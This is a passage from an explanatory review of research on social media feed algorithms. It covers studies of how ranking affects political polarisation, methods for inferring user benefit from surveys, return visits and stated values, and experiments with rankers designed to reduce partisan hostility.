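Newly followed accounts may not fully explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and off either. The researchers did not assign people's original feeds, and those who had picked the chronological one may have differed in ways that affected their reaction to the algorithm, such as caring more about controlling what they see. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The evidence about followed accounts also comes from fewer people, because only 556 of the 1,206 original users of the chronological feed shared their account names.

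### More and fewer hostile posts

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two feeds as they were. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved only one kind of post in their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that rearranged their algorithmic feeds as they loaded.

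An AI model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began. After three ordinary days, the extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week:

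- In an experiment with 727 people, it moved these hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group.
- In an experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the participants' own politics, so that they saw 23% more.

Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points higher than the comparison group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 points lower. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

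Both estimates are imprecise. The plausible range runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points for the reduction and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the increase, so either effect could be close to zero. But chance is less likely to produce both effects, each in the predicted direction. Short surveys shown in the feed during the week gave similar results, with somewhat stronger evidence. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any change on X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

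The hostile posts also affected people's mood. On a 100-point scale, participants who saw fewer of them reported about 5 points less anger while using X, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. By the end of the study, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in mood.

Piccardi and colleagues compare a change of two points with about three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the other party. This gives a sense of scale, but the effect must level off at some point. If every week of a calmer feed undid three years of polarisation, a year of it would undo about 150 years' worth. The experiment was too short to show when the effect levels off, and the effect may fade when the feed returns to normal.

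### Hostility or like-mindedness?

The simplest explanation for the different results is that hostile posts make people dislike the other party, while posts from people who share their politics do not. On Facebook, a neighbour's photo of a puppy counts as like-minded content if the neighbour votes the same way as the user. Removing that photo is unlikely to change how the user feels about the other party.

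The figures support this explanation, since the like-minded experiment on Facebook changed far more of the feed than Piccardi and colleagues' study did but reduced its hostility far less. Participants in the Facebook experiment saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day but only about one fewer uncivil post. Those in Piccardi and colleagues' study viewed 158 posts a day on average, so removing 91% of the hostile ones took away about 15 a day.

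In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi likewise argues that changing which political views people see often does little, whereas changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. Another expert quoted there, Daniel Gayo Avello, says that the X study appears to contradict the Facebook research. But it can be true both that a chronological feed does not reduce polarisation and that a less hostile feed does.

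The chronological experiment is harder to reconcile with this, because it cut uncivil posts on Facebook almost in half without reducing affective polarisation. One reason may be that uncivil posts made up only about 3% of what people saw under the algorithm. "Uncivil" is also a different category from the one Piccardi and colleagues used. It includes a post that swears at a referee, but may exclude a polite post arguing that the other party's voters are a threat to the country.

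Something else in the chronological feed may also have offset the benefit. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that it contained more hate speech, but Guess and colleagues found that uncivil content and slurs decreased on Facebook. The increase in untrustworthy content is a more plausible explanation, but it has little direct support, because the experiment that removed repeat sources of falsehoods found no change in people's beliefs.

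The amount of hostility could also explain why switching on X's algorithm did not affect how people felt about the other party. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm raised the share of hostile posts by only about 3 percentage points, while Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts amounting to nearly 10% of the feed. If the effect is proportional to the share of hostile posts, X's algorithm would make people about two-thirds of a point colder towards the other party, which Gauthier and colleagues probably could not have detected.

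The effect may not be proportional to the number of hostile posts, though. Adding 23% more of them changed people's feelings about as much as removing 91%. Both estimates have wide ranges, which may explain the similar results. The added posts may instead have had a stronger effect because they all fitted the user's own politics, whereas the removed posts could come from either side. If attacks on the other party do more damage when they come from people the user agrees with, like-mindedness would matter after all, but mainly in combination with hostility.

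The Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded posts may also not have shown people enough of the other side to make a difference, since most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. In the two-month Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, regular news from opposing outlets did reduce affective polarisation.

### Time and platform

Treatment length alone does not explain why some studies found an effect and others did not. The Meta experiments lasted three months and found no effect on affective polarisation, while Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week. Cunningham notes that participants in the Meta studies answered the relevant surveys after about six weeks on average, but that is still much longer than a week.

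Short experiments may still miss effects that build up slowly. Most participants in the Meta studies had used Facebook for years, and three months may not be enough to undo what they had learned from it. In the like-minded experiment, there was no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against this. The researchers also point out that removing like-minded posts might reduce polarisation less than adding them would increase it. They did not test the effect of adding posts because they thought it would be unethical to risk polarising people.

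Gauthier and colleagues' results give this possibility some support, because switching on X's algorithm changed people's policy views and switching it off did not reverse the effect. But newly followed accounts can't explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, because on X even switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation.

Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up about half of both X feeds in Gauthier and colleagues' study. In Guess and colleagues' study, they made up 14% of the Facebook feed and 5% of the Instagram feed for users who kept the ordinary algorithm. The studies identified political posts differently, but the gap is large enough to matter, because an algorithm that ranks few political posts has little opportunity to change anyone's political views. Piccardi and colleagues excluded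 people whose feeds contained less than 5% political or social content, so their results apply best to people who see at least some politics.

The direction of the shift on X may be specific to that platform and period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which happened to be conservative in the United States in 2023. In a country where the most engaging activists are on the left, a similar algorithm might move people left. Gauthier and colleagues add that the preferences of a platform's owner may matter.

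### From one user to a whole country

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users. A participant with a calmer feed still talked to friends who had the usual one. The chronological feeds on Facebook also contained posts that other people had found through the algorithm and shared. Politicians and commentators had as much reason as before to write hostile posts, because almost all of their audience still saw them. If a platform changed every feed, the people who post there might write differently.

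An effect below 0.03 SD is small compared with the rise in affective polarisation in the United States, which was about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020. But Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 to 20 times larger than what these experiments measure. By his account, they cut individual users' exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%, for about six weeks, after Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content.

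An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD. If polarisation rose at a steady rate, about 0.4 SD of the increase came after 2005, when social media was spreading. The experiments therefore can't rule out that social media caused all of the growth since then. But they give little reason to believe it, because the multiplier is a guess, 0.03 SD is close to the largest effect the data allow, and most of the actual estimates were near zero.

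Cunningham doubts for other reasons that social media was the main cause. Polarisation in the United States had been growing for two decades before social media appeared, and cable television and talk radio still spread a lot of partisan material. Affective polarisation rose in some of the other countries that adopted the same platforms and fell in others. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the Americans least likely to use the internet. That comparison ends four years before Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed, so it provides little evidence about the effects of current feeds.

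## How can a recommender learn what is good for its users?

To rank posts by how much good they do, a designer needs evidence of their benefits. Clicks are plentiful, but a click on a poker video doesn't show whether the viewer enjoys poker or is trying to give it up. Designers have therefore looked for evidence that depends less on impulse. They can ask people about a video they have just watched, track whether people come back, ask what they value in general, or let them adjust the feed themselves. Large platforms already use surveys and simple controls. Researchers have tried most of the other methods only in simulations or on a few hundred people.

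### From a few answers to a score for everyone

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop between academics and staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already asked users about particular posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" YouTube also says satisfaction surveys inform its recommendations.

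Few users see such a question on a given day, so the company trains a model to predict how each user would answer it about each post. The ranking score then includes this prediction along with predicted likes and replies.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for short videos on Facebook. Randomly chosen viewers rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta converts each rating to a yes or no and trains a small model to predict it, mainly from its existing ranking model's predictions about the viewer. Meta then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

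Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches made by Meta's earlier rule of thumb and 63.2% of those made by the new model. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it classes as matches. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a post that such a model places in the top half has about a 56% chance of belonging there, compared with 50% by chance. Even this small advantage is useful over thousands of posts, but the model predicts poorly whether a particular user will be glad to have seen a particular post. Several platforms also found that their models predicted answers better for some subjects and users than for others.

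### Choosing the question

In its test, Meta asked users about their interests, and the new feed did better on that question. But the man who is trying to give up poker could truthfully answer that a poker video matches his interests "a great deal".

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions. They put each question to a separate sample of about 60,000 to 76,000 users of a large video feed in 18 countries, then tested whether the answers helped to predict who would watch videos on the feed again the next day.

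| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour, background and details of the video | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus whether the video matched their interests | 78.2% |
| The same, plus how likely they were to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

The researchers built a ranking system that predicts how users would answer the last question. It boosts a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 76%, demotes it if the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves it alone. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but reported content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

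The table is less encouraging about using surveys to measure welfare. Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking whether the user benefited, but the answers did not improve the company's predictions of who would return the next day. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts return visits will tend to discard this one. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

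Small changes in a survey question's wording can also affect the answers. Platform staff at the workshop had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

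A designer could instead ask about people's lives as a whole, but those answers barely change when the ranking does. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually shift well-being and similar measures by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major change to its ranking, it found no difference in general well-being. Hiding like counts on Instagram made people 2% less likely to report comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but had no effect on their overall well-being. Designers therefore have to choose between narrow questions whose answers change with ranking and broad ones that cover more of what makes a life go well. Averages can also obscure larger effects on some users, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

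### Waiting to see who comes back

YouTube names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender's two goals. But platforms typically test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, and two experiments cited by Cunningham and colleagues show that such short tests can mislead. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

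Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to use this difference in timing. The title refers to the psychological distinction between fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their model, everything a user watches makes another visit more likely for a while. The effect of an impulse fades quickly, whereas the effect of a real benefit lasts. A simplified version, with impulses fading over about a day and benefits over about 20 days, is:

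extra visits per day = impulse × e^(−days) + benefit × e^(−days ÷ 20)

The table applies this to two invented videos.

| | Impulse | Benefit | Extra visits per day after 1 day | Extra visits per day after 7 days | Extra visits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clickbait | 1.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| Cookery lesson | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 6.1 |

A company that looked only at the next day would promote the clickbait, but it would choose the lesson if it waited a week. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a platform with enough records of visits can separate the two effects, although they tested the method only on simulated data.

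The method assumes that people keep coming back only to what benefits them. Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because people who were paid to use social media less were still using it less weeks after the payments stopped. If habits last that long, compulsive use will also raise the number of visits for weeks, and the model will count those visits as evidence of benefit. It would also count the students who stayed on TikTok for fear of missing out as satisfied users. The model can also miss real benefits, since someone who learns from one good video how to mend a dripping tap has no reason to come back for another.

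### Anchoring clicks to a rarer signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) use a rare signal that is easy to interpret to infer what more common signals mean. On Twitter, the rare signal was the "see less often" button. Hardly anyone presses it, but a person who does almost certainly did not want the post.

The simplest form of the method assumes that people press the button only on posts they don't want, and that they are equally likely to press it on any such post, whatever else they did with it. Then, for any kind of engagement:

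share of posts unwanted = how often people press the button on those posts ÷ how often they press it on unwanted posts

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the posts they don't want. If they press it on 2 in every 1,000 posts they have liked, then 0.2% ÷ 2% = 10% of the posts they like are unwanted. If they press it on 12 in every 1,000 posts they have lingered over, then 60% of those are unwanted, so the ranking should give little credit for lingering. The designer may not know the 2% figure and would have to get it another way, such as from a survey. Even without it, the designer can tell that a post someone lingers over is six times as likely to be unwanted as one they like.

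The second assumption is the weak point. Someone who has stared at an upsetting post for a minute may be more likely to press the button than someone who scrolled past a dull one. In that case, the method overestimates how many of the posts people linger over are unwanted. Milli and colleagues used a more complex model that allows for some links of this kind, but a designer still has to decide which ones to include.

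Facebook's experience suggests that negative signals are useful even though they are rare. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, "worth your time" survey ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. The survey is a useful check because it was separate from the clicks used to change the ranking.

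### Scoring posts by the user's values

Surveys and buttons collect users' judgments of one post at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) instead let people say what they care about in general. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which Epstein and colleagues also used to compare X's feed with its users' priorities.

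The AI model GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system then ranks posts by a weighted sum, as platforms do for engagement, but it uses value scores instead of likes and replies, and the user's weights instead of the company's.

Suppose Nadia sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and wealth to −0.5, and leaves the other sixteen values at 0. In one post, a former colleague announces a promotion and pay rise and thanks the people who helped. In another, a neighbour asks for volunteers to drive elderly patients to hospital.

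| | Caring | Achievement | Wealth | Nadia's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 |
| Hospital lifts | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The neighbour's post comes first. If Nadia wants to hear more about her friends' successes and raises achievement to 0.75, the post about the promotion scores 5.5 and ranks above the neighbour's.

GPT-4o's scores were reasonably accurate by human standards. On 4,562 posts that several people had also scored, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while an individual person's scores differed from the average of the other people's by 1.07.

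Two experiments tested whether users could see the effect in their own X feeds. In the first, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

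Guessing would give 50%, so the last figure is what we would expect if people could tell the feeds apart in only 23% of trials and guessed in the rest. The sliders did change the feeds a great deal, since the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06). People apparently find it hard to predict or recognise the combined effect of several values.

The experiments also did not measure whether anyone was better off or even preferred the new feed. Each lasted a single session, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that only a longer study could show whether people would choose to keep using such feeds.

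A more basic problem with treating this as a measure of welfare is that a post can express a value without promoting it in the reader's life. Nadia may read twenty posts about caring for the elderly and then be too tired to ring her grandmother. The scale also gives 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it, so a post mocking volunteers and a post listing bus times would both score 0 for caring.

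### A library of 78 values

A list of nineteen values may omit one that a user has in mind. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 145 values from six existing lists, including general psychological theories and studies of what people want from Reddit and from recommenders. They dropped values that an AI model could not identify in a single post and merged values that usually appeared together, which left 78. A browser extension scores posts on the values the user selects and reorders the X feed within five to ten seconds.

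Ten of the twelve people interviewed preferred the full library of 78 values to a single list. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 had the full library and the rest had one of the six lists. Among those with the full library, 89% used "knowledge, informativeness" and 32% used the least popular value. The average weight on "equality" was 0.50 among people with a shorter list and 0.07 among those with the full library.

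Kolluri and colleagues think people with more options replaced "equality" with more precise values such as "tolerance" or "care, compassion, empathy". That may be right, but people who face 78 options may also give less attention to each. For designers, the first explanation suggests that a longer list captures people's wishes better, while the second suggests that the answers depend on the length of the list.

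The researchers had to leave out some things that matter for welfare. They dropped "diversity of content", for example, because no single post can have it. Any method that scores posts one by one will miss the benefits of a varied feed and of closing the app to go to bed.

### Handing over the controls

Users can also tell a recommender directly what to change. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos in October 2025. Two months later, Instagram began to show American users the topics it had inferred they liked in Reels and let them type in others they wanted to see more or less of.

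*CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way for recommenders to handle requests in ordinary language, such as a request for respectful posts by people who disagree with the user. Checking every post against every request with a large AI model would be slow and expensive, so during training the large model judges whether users who had made various requests would approve of various items, and a much faster model learns to imitate those judgements. The recommender then adds the faster model's prediction to its ranking score as another term. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd who tried the system felt more in control than with ordinary settings.

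Few people use the controls they already have. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users touched any control other than the follow button. Participants hoped that AI assistants would help, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

Low use of feed controls is weak evidence that people are happy with their feeds, because many evidently have no strong view or never get round to changing the settings. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. One platform also increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and reminding people about them, and most of Allcott and colleagues' participants set time limits once the study had given them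 a tool for it.

People may also give up on controls because they can't see what the controls do. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held design workshops with 21 social media users who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants struggled to connect what they did on a platform with what later appeared in their feeds and how it made them feel. When they sketched better platforms, they added explicit controls and ways to explain what they had meant by engaging with a post.

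Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested a feed that shows people what it has inferred about them. In late 2021, they recruited 102 Americans to read political news for about an hour and vote 30 articles up or down. Half of them could also see a profile of the political slant and amount of coverage they were getting on each of eleven topics, such as abortion and taxes, and change both with sliders.

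Each article had a rating from the website AllSides, from −2 (strongly liberal) to 2 (strongly conservative), which the researchers used to measure how far a reader's recommendations were from the centre. Among readers whose recommendations started out moderately or very extreme, those with sliders moved their recommendations about 0.4 points towards the centre, while the recommendations of those without sliders changed little. Among readers who started near the centre, those with sliders tended to move away from it and those without tended to move closer. These differences between the groups are tentative because none meets the paper's stricter standard for multiple comparisons.

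In both groups, the recommendations became less varied by about the same amount. The sliders therefore made many readers' feeds less extreme without widening the range of views they saw. For example, a reader could get this result by swapping five strongly liberal and five strongly conservative articles for ten from the centre. People with sliders said they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less.

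### When people learn what the feed rewards

Any measure used to decide which posts get an audience gives people a reason to manipulate it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Some users already report or block posts strategically to keep other people from seeing them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or by estimating how trustworthy each user's reports are.

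Surveys are harder to rig because the platform picks respondents at random, so a group of activists can't all volunteer to answer. But people who write posts can still learn what kind the prediction model predicts users will rate highly. Value scores look easier to exploit. Because the scores for different values are added together, a shoe seller could gain points with many users at once just by adding a line about family, tradition and looking after the planet.

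Companies can also choose a measure because it gives the result they want. Platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Users may still answer sincerely, but a company that selects questions this way learns less from the answers than it appears to.

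Even if nobody manipulates the scores, people may use them to shut out those who differ from them. Epstein, a co-author of the slider study, warned of "value echo chambers", and the study raises the same concern. People's values vary with their politics, so a user can filter out much of the other side without mentioning a party. Someone who turns tradition down to −1 because wedding photos bore her may also stop seeing her conservative neighbours' arguments about schools. In the *Alexandria* experiment, about two in five people with the full library turned down "adherence to norms". They gave "broadminded" a positive weight on average, but a post praising open-mindedness may well come from someone who already agrees with the reader.

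Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can change the prevalence of a value, perhaps to the range that most other users see. For example, if nine out of ten users see at least three posts about tradition in every hundred, nobody could reduce the number below three. Such a limit would affect only users who had asked for something beyond it, so the designer would be overruling the preferences that the sliders were meant to record. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also mention bridging, which favours posts that appeal to people with different outlooks.

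## Can a feed be ranked to reduce hostility without losing its users?

A feed can match each user's values perfectly and still leave users hostile to one another. To prevent that, a designer has to choose some posts for their effect on relations between groups, even if users would have ranked them lower. Several research teams have built feeds with this aim.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

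Bridging favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. If X simply showed the notes with the highest approval, the side with more raters would decide. Its algorithm instead predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

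In the simplest case a rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The constant is the general level of ratings, and the rater term is high for people who approve of nearly everything. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a position on a scale centered on zero. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term captures the approval that the other parts leave unexplained, and X shows a note only if this term is high enough.

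Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are on the right, each with a viewpoint of 1, and ten are on the left, each with a viewpoint of −1. The constant is 0.4 and all the rater terms are 0.

| | Approval on the right | Approval on the left | Overall approval | Note term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note liked by both sides | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note liked by one side | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

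For the second note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the right and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the left. A simple vote could not distinguish the two notes, but if X requires a note term of at least 0.4, only the first appears.

The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who rate alike end up with similar viewpoints. It needs no data on anyone's politics. It also penalises large values, and large note terms more than large viewpoints, so it credits a note with general appeal only when viewpoints can't explain the approval. The viewpoint scale reflects whatever raters disagree about most, which could be party politics, a war or a football club.

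Community Notes uses its formula to decide whether to attach a note to a post, not to rank posts in the feed. A platform could rank posts by applying the same formula to likes, but many posts reach hardly anyone on the other side, so the formula would have too little data. An AI model can fill this gap by estimating how each side would react.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested one such model alongside four other designs. Their 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, X or Reddit was about to show, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed a rearranged feed. About 2,700 participants, chosen at random, kept the platform's own ranking. The experiment ran for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and the rest of the participants each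 got one of five rankers:

- *Uprank Bridging* ordered posts and comments by how much reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, shared interest and personal experience an AI classifier found in them.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but subtracted points for things like insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to find valuable.
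- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Despite the names, only *Diverse Approval* resembles the bridging in Community Notes. Its AI model gave each post a score from 1 to 5 for each party, and the lower score had to be at least 3. A post with a 5 for Democrats and a 2 for Republicans ranked below one with a 3 for each, despite its higher average. The first two rankers scored how people wrote, so a courteous post that only one party liked could still rank high.

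Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in other people rose slightly. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change detectably.

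Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. This measure covered whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

The table gives the results for each ranker. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Quality of experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
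|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

Only two rankers reduced polarisation significantly on their own. One was *Add News*, but it also made people's experiences worse and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones has the best overall record. It did better than the version that only promoted constructive posts, which suggests that demoting hostility matters, but the difference could be due to chance.

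The results for *Diverse Approval* are disappointing for supporters of bridging, but inconclusive. It cut time on X by about a sixth and had no clear effect on polarisation, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the most successful rankers. The researchers also did not systematically check the AI model's predictions of what each party would value, whereas Community Notes relies on real ratings.

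### How much is a point and a half?

The average gap between participants' ratings of the two parties was about 40 points, and the rankers narrowed it by less than 4%. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with about two and a half years of growth in Americans' partisan dislike. The reduction is close to the 2.1 points Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. The change of 1.5 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the plausible range runs from a fall of 3 points to no change. The fall in the polarisation index is significant at the 5% level, but it would not be after a strict correction for testing ten main outcomes. The decline in people's experiences would still be significant after that correction.

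About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer towards the other party. Neither change is significant alone. Many people would welcome the added warmth towards the other party but have mixed feelings about the cooling towards their own, since a democracy needs people who care enough about a party to work for it.

The participants also had little exposure to the altered feeds, because they spent only about ten minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. The effect does not seem to depend on regular users of X, since polarisation fell just as much when the researchers left out everyone who had spent more than five minutes a week there before the study. Among people who had not used X at all, the estimate was about half as large and indistinguishable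 from zero.

Other attempts to reduce partisan hostility have had larger effects, averaging 5.4 points in a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But most of those were single sessions, such as an exercise or a conversation, which are hard to repeat across a whole country and whose effects may soon wear off. A platform can run a ranker every day for all its users. The final survey came three to four months after the rankers started. Stray and colleagues argue that users mostly adjust to ranking changes within about three months, so they expect the effect to last.

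### Three feeds on Bluesky

The browser extension could only alter feeds the platforms had already put together. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, built entire feeds on Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets outside developers supply the ranking. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and assigned each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election.

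One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, using their popularity on Bluesky and their similarity to posts the user had liked. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", also started from predicted engagement but adjusted the scores of political posts. It raised constructive ones and lowered those that were toxic or came from "super posters", accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours.

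The adjustment can be small. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 1.02 if the post was wholly constructive and by 0.965 if it was wholly toxic, so a toxic post needed about 1,480 likes to rank level with a constructive post that had 1,000. Toxic posts made up 2.9% of all posts in the pilot and 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts. With the adjustment, they made up 2.8% of the top 250.

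In the main experiment, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The researchers had built the feed themselves, so they could tell where the toxic posts came from. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from accounts outside a user's network were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside it.

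The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and its users said after the election that they enjoyed Bluesky more. The diversified feed still contained more political and emotional content than the real mix of posts on Bluesky, though less than the engagement feed did. The chronological feed came closest to that mix.

People on the engagement feed thought their own political group disliked the other side more than people on the chronological feed thought theirs did, especially after the election. Unexpectedly, before the election they also gave a lower estimate of the share of toxic political posts on Bluesky, by almost 4 percentage points, although their own feeds contained more of them. They also thought other users were less tolerant of such posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. (The university's article reports the opposite of this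 last result.) Perhaps people who see a lot of outrage also see others objecting to it. All of these impressions were rough, since people on the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 percentage points.

None of the feeds noticeably changed what people posted, liked or shared. The experiment was also too small to detect a change in people's own dislike of the other party as small as the one the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found. Referees pointed this out before the study began, according to the published reviews, and Brady and colleagues focused mainly on perceptions instead. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a platform with a more even political mix.

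### If a whole platform changed its ranking

Stray and colleagues expect a ranker to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts it for everyone, which would extend it to people's phones. If the participants did half their scrolling on a computer, and if the effect grows in proportion to exposure, full coverage would double the effect to 3 points and still leave a gap of 37 points.

The larger gains may come from changes in what people post. Politicians, for instance, would lose reach by insulting their opponents, so they might do it less. Users who became less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts with their friends. Experiments on individual users cannot measure these effects, so it is a guess that they would be large.

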